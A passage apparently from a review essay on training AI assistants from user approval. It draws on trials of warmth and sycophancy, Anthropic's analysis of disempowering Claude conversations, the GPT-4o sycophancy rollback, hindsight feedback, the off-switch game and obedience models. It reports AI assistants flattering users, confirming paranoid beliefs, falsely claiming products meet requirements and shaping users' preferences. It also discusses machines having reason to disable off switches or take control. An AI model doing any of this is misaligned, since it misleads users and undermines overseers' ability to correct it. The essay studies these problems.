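They controlled this behaviour with a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity as it wrote. Adding the whole vector made Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, very warm and sociable, and subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers used five levels between these extremes. Users can often get a model to ignore a written instruction to be friendly, but they could not easily undo the steering, so each participant stayed at the assigned level.

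The researchers ran two randomised trials. In one, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 adults had a single conversation and answered more questions roughly a month later. The researchers randomly assigned the model's level of warmth, whether each person discussed personal matters or British policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. In the four-week trial, participants rated the model after every conversation on scales from 0 to 100.

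| Outcome in the month-long trial | Two warm levels compared with two cold levels |
|---|---|
| Engaging, first session | 11 points higher |
| Engaging, twentieth session | 4 points higher |
| Helpful, whole month | No significant difference (0.2 points) |
| Sad that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 points higher |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher |
| Emotional health after the month | No discernible difference |
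| Social health after the month | No discernible difference |

The warm versions' lead in engagingness shrank by 62 per cent. Participants who had the warm versions gradually tired of them, while those who had the cold versions found them more engaging over time. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, like those developers typically train on, overestimate how much people will like warm behaviour in the long run.

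The lead shrank but did not reverse, so a developer choosing between the warm and cold versions would have made the same choice after the first session as after the twentieth. If the lead had kept shrinking at the same rate, it would have disappeared after about 11 more sessions, but the trial ended too early to test this.

The size of the lead still matters because warmth can make a model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with or flatter users instead of giving accurate answers or good advice. On a sycophancy test, the model scored 37 per cent at the coldest setting the researchers tried and 89 per cent at the warmest, though these settings went slightly beyond the range in the trials. A developer might accept some flattery for an 11-point gain in engagingness but not for a 4-point gain.

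Participants did not rate the warm versions as more helpful, and this hardly changed over the month. They could enjoy a conversation more without thinking it had helped them more, whereas Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers let their low opinion of an answer affect their judgment of its accuracy. If participants had only chosen which conversation they preferred, a developer could not have distinguished enjoyment from perceived help.

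How much participants liked the model also did not always match how much they wanted to keep using it. Over the month, participants in every condition grew sadder about the week's conversations ending, mostly because of a jump in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. They also felt less understood by the model over time, and both trends were stronger with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues classed 23 per cent of participants as showing signs of dependency, meaning that they liked the model less over time but were sadder to stop. The researchers estimate that giving 23 people a warm version instead of a cold one would add one person to this group. But 45 per cent liked the model more over time and were also sadder to stop, which is also how an ordinary friendship develops.

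The researchers measured benefit with standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social connection, given before and after the month. The warm versions made no discernible difference. For emotional health, the estimated effect was zero, and the margin of error ruled out all but very small effects in either direction. People did feel 2.5 points better right after talking to a warm version, but that advantage faded too. Participants' liking for the warm versions was therefore a poor guide to benefit, though the warm versions do not seem to have harmed them.

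People at first found personal conversations more engaging than discussions of policy, but after a month those who had talked about personal matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed policy. A comparison with people who had only one conversation suggests that the policy group improved and the personal group did not change. Personal conversations may therefore have taken up time without doing harm, but this explanation is tentative because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the single-conversation and month-long trials.

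The participants were also paid members of the general population who talked about assigned subjects for a few minutes a day. Someone who seeks out an AI companion because they are ill or lonely could gain or lose much more. Still, the researchers found that people liked a moderately warm version best and that the typical model released in 2025 was a little cooler than that, so a developer following ratings would probably make it warmer.

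### Being agreed with

Sycophancy often involves bad advice, though warmth need not. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared 11 models' responses to personal dilemmas with people's responses. The models endorsed the user's actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving someone. In experiments, people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model came away more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more, rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again.

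The approval and the possible harm came from the same conversation, so a developer who trained on the ratings would make the harm more common. But Cheng and colleagues measured what participants said they intended to do, not how their conflicts turned out. Some participants may have been right not to apologise.

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), five hundred Americans described a personal situation and had a short conversation about it with each of three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, in random order. One version agreed with them, one set out several perspectives without taking sides, and one questioned their reasoning. When asked which version they would most like to continue with, 54.6 per cent chose the one that agreed with them, compared with the third expected if people chose at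 random.

The people who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. People who chose the questioning version more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

The majority may not have made a mistake. Someone who has just had a row with her sister may want sympathy first and advice later, or no advice at all. But a developer who sees only which response she chose can't tell that she chose it for sympathy. Training on that choice could make the assistant more agreeable even with someone who wants advice on whether to lend her brother money.

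What people say they want from an AI also differs from what they choose. In a separate survey, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people how important various kinds of support would be, either from someone close to them or from an AI. People valued care and reassurance far more from a person, but valued practical advice about equally from both. Yet when other participants tried the assistants, most chose the one that was best at making them feel understood.

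The researchers then followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some had 12 conversations with one of the three versions of the AI, and a control group had none. The researchers chose topics that involved questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or going without sleep. People rated the agreeable version as more helpful throughout, and felt more understood by it as time went on. A developer who waited three weeks to ask for ratings would still have found people pleased with it.

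By then, those people were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people who had used the neutral version (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they did not spend less time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people came to feel nearly as well understood by the AI as by their friends and family, so their friends and family compared less well. The difference is small, and social satisfaction was an exploratory measure. The versions did not differ in their effect on emotional well-being.

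One result from Ibrahim and colleagues is hard to square with Cheng and colleagues' findings. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, talking to the agreeable version did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than talking to the neutral one did. The two groups measured different things, and people can blame someone but still be willing to make up with them. The choice of comparison may also matter. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that comparing a sycophantic AI with one that challenges people doesn't separate the effect of agreement from the effect of not being challenged.

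### Thumbs-up in real conversations

Experiments can show that people like agreement, but not how often assistants agree with them in harmful ways in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models classify the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones.

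Researchers looked for what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation will lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. In one group of conversations, Claude assured users that family members or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. In another, it called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users to leave. In a third, it wrote every message in a courtship, including the emojis, and specified how many hours to wait before replying.

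The most common severe form was the potential to distort someone's beliefs, which the researchers found in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

To find out what users thought of such conversations, Sharma and colleagues used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

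| What the classifier found in the conversation | Share of thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe disempowerment potential, of any of the three kinds | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| Signs that the user had made a value judgment, or acted, in a way that was not their own | Well below average |

The low approval in the last row partly results from the method. The classifier often identified these cases by the user's regret, such as saying "it wasn't me" after sending a message Claude had drafted. Someone who writes that is unlikely to press thumbs-up. The contrast with false beliefs is still informative. A man who sends a woman a scripted message and finds that she has blocked him quickly learns that something went wrong, but one whom Claude has convinced that his neighbours are spying on him may never learn that they aren't, and so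 have no reason to lower his rating. Users' ratings seem to reflect a harm only when users experience and recognise its consequences before they rate.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would push Claude towards disempowering answers. They wrote 360 requests designed to elicit them, for example by asking Claude to confirm a doubtful belief, and sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then used best-of-N sampling, in which a reward model picked the best of one, two, four or more of those answers. Anthropic had trained this reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. If it favoured disempowering answers, they should have been picked more often as the number of options grew.

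The share of disempowering answers barely changed. Users' thumbs ratings seemed to favour such answers. The reward model did not, but it did not discourage them either. This evidence is limited because the AI model that labelled answers as disempowering was inconsistent, which could have hidden a modest effect, and because the requests were artificial. Anthropic also had not trained the reward model on users' thumbs ratings alone, so the result does not show what would happen to a model trained only on them.

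Sharma and colleagues acknowledge limits in the thumbs data. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious one. People who rate conversations may not be typical users. The researchers could not follow anyone from one conversation to the next, so they missed regret that came later or that the user never mentioned to Claude. They also studied only Claude.

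They also suggest that the high ratings might reflect "a robust human desire to defer". A mother worn out by a custody dispute may be glad to have an AI word her emails, just as she might be glad to leave them to a solicitor. If she has the right to decide how to run her life, that plausibly includes the right to hand over part of it. Sharma and colleagues agree that deferring to an AI is not disempowering in itself. On their account, whether it disempowers her depends on whether her beliefs stay accurate and the emails reflect her values, and her thumbs-up does not show either.

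### The GPT-4o update and the users who wanted the model back

OpenAI had already released an overly agreeable model on 25 April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company described what happened in two posts that year, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

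The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in a live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy to weigh against the users' approval, so it had only the testers' impression. It relied on the users' approval and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It said it had focused too much on short-term feedback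 and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The case shows that a developer can rely on approval and regret the result within days. It is weaker evidence of how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no experiment that separated their effects. After the release, many users complained and posted examples of absurd flattery. These later opinions corrected the earlier ones, so the case does not show that users' judgment failed altogether. The complaints came from a much larger group than the one that gave the earlier opinions, and its members had used the model for their own purposes and could compare their experiences.

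In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. After many people objected, OpenAI restored the older model for paying users within days. When it announced GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT in early 2026, OpenAI said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, but that some had valued its warmth and conversational style. Some of them protested again. They wanted to keep a model that many of them had used for a year or more, not the April update, which had lasted only a few days.

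One can read the protests as good evidence that GPT-4o was helping these people. They had used it for months, and unlike a rater comparing two answers, they knew what it had done for them. Some relied on it for creative work and others for companionship. Mill would expect them to know better than OpenAI whether that companionship was worth having. Treating their attachment as a symptom also dismisses their judgment about their own lives, which is close to what Shiffrin finds insulting in paternalism.

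The other reading is that people can badly miss something that was not helping them, as people who quit smoking can miss cigarettes. Kirk and colleagues' participants grew sadder about losing the model even as they felt less understood by it, and the warmer versions brought no measurable benefit to their health. On this reading, the protests show that people found GPT-4o hard to give up, but not that it was good for them.

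Each could be true of some users. The number of protesters doesn't help decide between them, because people who barely noticed the change, or felt better for it, had little reason to post about it. A better test would withdraw a model from randomly chosen users some months before the rest and compare how the two groups were doing. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) mentions an experiment of this kind with Facebook, in which people who deactivated their accounts before the 2018 American election reported greater well-being.

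### Asking after the consequences

If raters approve too early, a developer could ask them later. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose a version that does not require waiting. After a conversation, a model predicts what the user would do next and what would result. The rater sees this simulated outcome before giving a verdict.

Their main example is a shopping assistant. A customer wants a television with 8K resolution, a very sharp picture. The assistant can see the features of three televisions, but the customer knows only what it tells her. The researchers scored her result as follows:

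- 0 if she buys nothing;
- −1 if she buys a television without the feature she needs;
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable television divided by the price she paid.

If the cheapest suitable set costs £800 and she pays £1,000 for another suitable one, the score is 0.8.

Now suppose that none of the three has 8K resolution. An honest assistant says so, and she leaves with nothing, for a score of 0. A dishonest one says that the cheapest has it. If she thinks this is 90 per cent likely to be true, the purchase looks to her as if it is worth:

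0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

She therefore prefers the dishonest assistant if she rates the conversation as soon as it ends. Once the television arrives, she discovers the purchase was worth −1.

In general terms, the two kinds of rating look like this:

rating before = Σ (probability the user gives an outcome × its value to her)

rating after = Σ (probability the simulation gives that outcome × its value to her)

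An assistant can raise the rating a user gives before the outcome by making her expect a better one. It can raise the rating she gives after seeing a simulated outcome only if it gets her to do something that turns out better in the simulation. The developer bases the simulation on the facts and the user's action, and leaves out the assistant's claims. Liang and colleagues argue that the assistant therefore can't gain by overselling a product, so the method can help even when the simulation is imperfect. The simulation's mistakes could still teach the assistant to recommend the wrong things.

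The researchers trained two small Llama models, using 10,000 comparisons for each task. A larger Llama model played the customer, predicted the outcomes and gave the ratings. With ordinary feedback, the customer's satisfaction rose throughout training while her results got worse, until on average she would have done better to buy nothing. In one conversation, the assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did. When the rater saw the predicted outcome first, satisfaction and results rose together, and the assistant admitted that no television met the requirement. This worked even when the rater saw only part of the outcome. The researchers found a similar pattern for restaurant recommendations and advice on choosing courses.

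The effect also appeared outside shopping. On TruthfulQA and two other sets of tests, the models trained with hindsight did better than the models trained with ordinary feedback, which did worse than before training.

Most of this evidence comes from a simulated customer, who may be easier to fool than a real one. Liang and colleagues also ran a study with human participants, in which hindsight training improved people's purchases and their satisfaction. But the study's tasks suit the method unusually well, because the customer has one clear requirement and the purchase either meets it or doesn't.

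The tenant's letter is harder to simulate, because the simulation would have to predict how her landlord would react. It might get this wrong if it didn't know that he is her uncle. Simulating the effect of a year's conversations with an agreeable companion would be harder still. The prediction would depend on how the simulation's developers think friendships work, and the rater would be judging a predicted outcome rather than the actual one.

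Judgments made after the real outcome don't depend on a simulation, but they can still mislead. People misremember experiences, as Kahneman and colleagues found when participants held a hand in cold water, and a good decision can turn out badly through bad luck. A tenant may blame a sensible letter for failing when her landlord was bankrupt. Bad luck should average out over many tenants, but a memory error they share would not.

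### When the assistant has changed the person judging

Relying on hindsight also assumes that the person's later judgment is the right one. That is reasonable for a television, since its resolution doesn't depend on what the assistant said. But an assistant that talks to someone for months can change what that person cares about, so their later approval may be partly a result of the assistant's influence.

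*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to help her eat better. She tells it to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. But its developers have trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries achieves this better than encouraging her to keep up good habits. Alice ends up eating badly but feeling content, and she approves of how the assistant treated her, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help.

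They express the problem in numbers with a man named Bob. An assistant can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob starts out disliking such material, so the first recommendation is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a believer. From then on, each one is worth +100. After ten recommendations, the total of Bob's reactions at the time is:

−100 + 9 × 100 = 800

A system trained to maximise this total would learn to convert him in any run of more than two recommendations. Carroll and colleagues think recommendation systems that learn from clicks work roughly like this.

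Asking Bob at the end makes matters worse, because the converted Bob values all ten recommendations at +100. Using his original preferences protects him if the assistant meets him before he becomes a believer. But if it meets him afterwards, it would keep recommending conspiracy theories indefinitely, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. The researchers call this lock-in. They also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a man's preferences while he is attached to unhealthy ways of thinking, and then encourages that thinking long after he might have begun to question it.

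Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no single way of behaving is best by every set of preferences the person could come to have. More data about Bob would not resolve the ambiguity, since both sets of his preferences are already known exactly, and the numbers alone can't resolve it either. Suppose the assistant recommends difficult novels, which Bob dislikes until he has read one and then loves. The numbers could be the same as before, but most people would be glad that the assistant had persisted.

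The researchers compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each either rewards some influence that seems objectionable or is so cautious that the assistant may do nothing in many situations. One of the cautious rules lets the assistant act only if the result is at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person could have. This rule would protect Bob from both the conspiracy theories and the novels. It would also offer little to the man in a case adapted from Parfit, who longs to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it.

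They don't conclude that helping people is hopeless. Friends, teachers and parents change what people want all the time, and often do so acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should count. But a teacher usually influences a class, and other people can see what she is doing, whereas a widely used assistant can push millions of people in the same direction, in private, without its developers noticing that their training rewards this.

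Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence people's preferences, and they look for limits on how. One of their conditions is that the person should endorse what happened when they look back on it. As the converted Bob would endorse it, they add others. An assistant should not increase the factual errors on which someone's preferences depend. It also should not move those preferences too far or too fast. They state the last condition roughly as:

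Σ distance(preferences with the assistant, preferences without it) ≤ B

The sum runs over each step of the interaction, B is a fixed limit on the total change, and a second limit applies to each step.

The condition about facts clearly separates the conspiracy theories, which would give Bob false beliefs, from the novels, which need not. It helps less with Alice. The assistant would break the rule if it told her that her diet was safe, but it could stop mentioning her health and suggest food she enjoyed without saying anything false.

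To apply the limit on change, a developer would have to know what someone would have wanted without the assistant. Nobody can observe this for one person, but a randomised trial can estimate it for a group. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants were nearly 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship after a month with a warm version than after a month with a cold one. Because assignment was random, the versions probably caused the difference. Whether 6 points is too many depends on B and the baseline, which Kanwal and Tran leave open. They suggest that for a student the right comparison might be a human tutor, who would also have changed what the student wanted.

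## Whether an outsider can tell a mistake from a preference

Developers who distrust people's immediate approval could try treating some choices as mistakes and training on what people really wanted instead. But it is hard to decide which choices were mistakes, because someone who chooses badly can behave exactly like someone with unusual tastes.

### Three explanations of one late night

Suppose a woman chats with an AI companion at 1 a.m. every night, although she has to get up at 7. She may value the conversation more than the sleep, in which case she is choosing well. She may value the sleep more but lack the self-control to stop. Or she may have no preference either way and keep typing out of habit.

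Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat each explanation of a person's behavior as a pair made up of a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives the value of each option to her. The planner is how she gets from those values to an action, including any bias or weakness of will. A pair fits if the planner, applied to the reward function, produces what she does.

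| Explanation | Value of chatting | Value of sleep | How she decides | What she does at 1 a.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes the chat | 1 | 0 | Takes the more valuable option | Chats |
| She lacks self-control | 0 | 1 | Answers whatever message is on the screen | Chats |
| She acts from habit | 0 | 0 | Repeats what she did the night before | Chats |

All three predict that she will chat again tomorrow, so watching her for another month would not favour any of them.

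Ng and Russell described how many sets of values can fit the same choices. This problem is worse when the observer doesn't know how well a person chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner, meaning a rule for turning a reward function into behaviour, that produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is almost trivial, since one can always pick a planner that produces the person's actual behaviour whatever she values. The result holds even if the observer knows what she would do in every possible situation.

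Drawing on earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine with no information beyond a person's behavior can't act safely on her behalf. Whatever it does, she might have values by which the loss is at least half the largest possible.

### Why the simplest explanation is no help

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits the woman's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so its program can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. Three odd explanations are hardly any longer than that:

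- she values nothing and simply behaves this way;
- she values doing exactly what she does at each moment;
- she values the opposite of everything she does, and always picks the worst option.

A believable explanation of someone's choices has to be detailed enough to specify when they go wrong and by how much. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's preferences would have to include the size of such effects.

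Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not even show whether she likes sleep or hates it. If we reverse all the values in a believable explanation and also reverse how she responds to them, the new explanation predicts the same behaviour and takes only a slightly longer program.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the odd explanations are among the simplest, provided the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They acknowledge that they have not proved that the right explanation is more complex. They conjecture that it is, partly because nobody has found a simple rule for inferring preferences from behaviour. But even if somebody found one, the right explanation would be at most slightly simpler than the odd ones.

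### What engagement data leave out

Online services often infer what people want from how long they stay. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this inference can go wrong even for a company that cares only about its users' welfare. In the paper's model, each user has two selves. The reflective self decides whether to open the app and would like to leave once the user has had enough, but the impulsive self may keep using it.

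They designed the model for feeds of posts and videos, but it can also describe a chat if each exchange of messages counts as one item. It has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an exchange while she still wants to chat;
- W is the value of what she could do instead, such as sleep;
- q is the probability, after each exchange, that she still wants more;
- p is the probability that an exchange hooks her impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness.

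Her expected benefit and the expected length of a session are then:

benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

The length is the number of exchanges she wants plus the number she has after that. If her expected benefit is negative, she doesn't open the app.

Suppose an exchange she wants is worth 2 and the same time asleep is worth 1. With companion A, q is 0.9 and p is 0, so she has ten exchanges on average, wants all of them, and gets a benefit of 10. With companion B, q is about 0.83 and p is 0.8, so on average she has six exchanges she wants and then four she doesn't, and her benefit is only 6 − 4 = 2. The company sees an average of ten exchanges in both cases.

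If the company makes companion B more moreish, raising p to 0.85, the average session grows to 11.7 exchanges and her benefit falls to 0.3. Once p passes about 0.86, she is better off never opening the app, so she quits. Until then, a company that measures only session length would think the app was improving.

Sessions can also get longer because a companion takes ten exchanges to give an answer it could have given in one. But a moreish conversation may be worth having. If changes that make the companion harder to leave also make it more interesting, session length and benefit to the user can rise together for a while. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement is nearly best for users when nothing is very moreish and everything on offer has roughly equal value.

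Circumstances affect engagement too. Stanford's course slides compare a professor who writes 800-word reviews with a postdoc who writes 400 words at midnight after a 60-hour week. The professor may write more because of extra time rather than greater expertise. A nurse who chats at 1 a.m. may simply have finished a late shift.

Even with perfect data, the model doesn't prove that the woman would rather be asleep, because Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones. Rizzo and Whitman dispute that assumption.

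### Evidence that would separate the explanations

A company willing to make that assumption can learn more by asking users. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying them after a session, or comparing how long they wanted to stay with how long they stayed. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but moreish. A company can also check whether longer sessions come with fewer visits, which would suggest some people are staying away to avoid getting hooked.

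Changes to the app can provide further evidence. The three explanations of the 1 a.m. chat suggest different responses to the following tests.

| Test | She likes the chat | She lacks self-control | She acts from habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app suggests a break at 1 a.m. | Carries on | Often stops | Often stops |
| In the afternoon, the app offers a free midnight lock | Declines it | Sets it | Doesn't bother |
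| The app is down for a week | Misses the chats | Is relieved to sleep | Soon finds another routine |

The break helps distinguish liking from poor self-control and habit, and the lock helps distinguish poor self-control from habit. Neither test is conclusive on its own. She might enjoy the chats but set the lock because her sister nags her, or she might lack self-control but not set the lock because she wrongly believes she can manage without it.

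A determined sceptic could explain all of these results differently. Perhaps the woman really wants to chat, and she is irrational in the afternoon, when articles about screen time have made her anxious. To rule this out, we have to assume something like "people judge better when temptation is not in front of them". Behaviour alone cannot establish this kind of assumption, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, one about what people are likely to value or what counts as reasoning well.

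Armstrong and Mindermann don't think this makes the problem hopeless. People constantly judge when others are being irrational and often agree, so they must share many such assumptions, which a developer could try to write down. But the two also cite evidence that this agreement has limits. In one line of research, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In an experiment, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

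Evidence about how someone reached a decision could also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand, but her opponent Bob is playing as if his were stronger. She calls his bet. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose because of his confidence. Anyone who could read her reasoning as a computer program could tell which, as long as they knew what each step stood for, but that condition is hard to meet for a human brain.

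### Whether there is an inner chooser to recover

There may be no fact about what the woman really wants. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes, and try to correct for them, assume a rational agent inside each person. Sugden also makes this objection to nudging.

Their objection resembles the one against informed-preference theories, but applies to small choices as well as to whole ways of life. Suppose the woman were wide awake, attentive and strong-willed. She might still keep chatting when the companion's last message was funny and go to bed when it was dull, without any settled view of how much a late conversation was worth. Correct reasoning does not require her to have such a view, and if she has none, no data about her could reveal it.

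Hausman criticised the paper. In their reply, *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledged that he did not fully endorse the approach they were attacking. A later paper, *The econ within or the econ above*, defends purification without an inner agent. It appeals to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together rather than how she reasons. On this view, an observer can say that the woman's afternoon plan conflicts with her choice at night without imagining a perfect reasoner inside her. But the observer can't tell from the conflict alone which of the two she should give up.

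In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed judging people's welfare without looking for hidden preferences. They describe each choice by the options available and the conditions in which the person chose, such as the time of day or the order of a menu. One option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the woman sometimes reads junk mail at night, but never when she could chat or sleep, then chatting and sleeping both rank above junk mail. She chooses sleep when she plans her night in the afternoon but chooses chatting at 1 a.m., so their method doesn't rank those two.

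This describes her choices accurately, but it gives no guidance on the question that made anyone want to correct her. Bernheim and Rangel would let an analyst discard choices if there was evidence that the person had misunderstood the options, perhaps by misreading the clock. That can turn conflicting choices into a clear ranking. But discarding every choice she makes when tired raises the original problem again, because someone has to decide that tiredness makes her choices mistaken rather than just different.

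### When a machine should ask first

A machine may have to act without knowing whether a person is making a mistake. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study when a machine designed only to benefit someone should let her stop it. The machine can act at once, propose the action and wait for her decision, or switch itself off. If she stops it or it switches itself off, the result is worth 0. If it acts, the result is worth U to her, an amount the machine does not know. Its incentive to wait is:

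E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here π(U) is the probability that she allows the action, and E is an average over the possible values of U. If she always decides correctly, she stops only harmful actions, so the expression can't be negative and the machine loses nothing by asking.

Suppose the companion could lock the chat until morning. The lock is worth 10 to the woman if she really wants to sleep and −10 if she really wants to talk. The table gives the average value of locking and of asking, depending on how sure the companion is that she wants to sleep.

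| | 60 per cent sure | 95 per cent sure |
|---|---|---|
| Lock without asking | 2 | 9 |
| Ask, if she always answers correctly | 6 | 9.5 |
| Ask, if she answers correctly 80 per cent of the time | 4 | 7.5 |
| Ask, if she answers correctly half the time | 1 | 4.5 |

If either mistake would be equally bad, the companion should ask the woman whenever she is more likely to be right than it is. Suppose she is right 80 per cent of the time. The companion should ask her if it is 60 per cent confident that it should lock the chat, but lock it without asking if it is 95 per cent confident.

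Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. Treating an adult the same way at 1 a.m. is much harder to justify, because the companion would first have to know how often she was wrong, and it can't learn that from her choices alone.

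A developer could make a machine ask a person more often by programming it to be less confident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the machine becomes less useful if it is less confident than the evidence warrants. Their game, in which the person can switch the machine off, leaves out other sources of information about what the person wants. If the machine had such a source, it might have a reason to disable the off switch first and find out what the person wants afterwards.

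### When acting on inferred preferences beats obedience

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, consider a person who gives a machine a series of orders. The machine knows the features of each option, such as how much sleep it allows, but not how much she cares about them. It learns this from her orders and can then follow them or do something else. In their model, her orders follow Boltzmann rationality, but with value divided by β instead of multiplied by it, so a larger β means more random mistakes. They define the advantage of letting the machine decide as:

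advantage = average of (value of what the machine does − value of what she ordered)

They prove that if her orders are imperfect in this way and the machine's model of her is right, the best machine does better than one that always obeys. The best machine infers what she wants from the general pattern of her orders and ignores the occasional bad one. The more random her mistakes, the greater its eventual advantage, though it also takes longer to learn.

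Suppose the woman orders the companion each night to continue or to stop. The right order is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. If β is 1, she gives the right order on 73 per cent of nights, so a companion that always obeys earns an average of 0.73. Now suppose she wants to stop on nights before a working day, which are three in five, and to continue on the others. A companion that learns this pattern earns 1.00, which is 0.27 more than the obedient one.

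If the companion's model leaves out whether she works the next day, it can learn only one preference for all nights. About 55 per cent of her orders are to stop, so the companion concludes that she wants to stop and stops every night. It is right on only 60 per cent of nights. The advantage is now −0.13, so she would be better off with a companion that simply obeyed.

In simulations with ten options and ten features, Milli and colleagues found that machines lacking relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than obedient ones. Machines with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than obedient ones. Leaving out a relevant feature is therefore more dangerous than including an irrelevant one.

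They also propose a way for a machine to detect features missing from its model. The machine obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one separately, whether any preferences in its model would make that order the best one. If it often finds none, its model is probably incomplete and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this improved results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't. But it would not help the woman, because with only two options, some preference can always explain a single order.

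A related weakness is the assumption that mistakes are random. One of the learning methods that Milli and colleagues study acts the same way even if it misjudges how random the woman's orders are, but that doesn't protect against errors in a consistent direction. Suppose the companion takes working days into account, but poor self-control makes her order it to continue on 73 per cent of the nights before a working day. It would infer that she wanted to chat on those nights and continue every time, whereas an obedient companion would stop on the other 27 per cent.

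Milli and colleagues conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now developers should make them err on the side of obedience.

### What would justify an override

In the off-switch calculation with equal stakes, a machine should overrule anyone less likely to be right than it is. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that, by the same reasoning, a machine that only maximised people's inferred preferences would gain by taking control from everyone, because nobody is perfectly rational. They note that their mathematics does not yet include self-determination. The moral case against overriding people would hold even if the machine's inferences were correct.

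Even someone who thinks a large enough benefit can outweigh that objection needs evidence of a mistake other than the disputed choice itself. If the woman thinks it is 11 p.m. because her clock is wrong, the companion can identify the error without knowing how much she values sleep. But it can also just tell her the time, so the case for overriding is limited to emergencies like Mill's unsafe bridge and to people who, like the toddler, can't understand the correction. A suggested break that she can skip also needs far less justification than a lock, because it does less harm if the companion is wrong.

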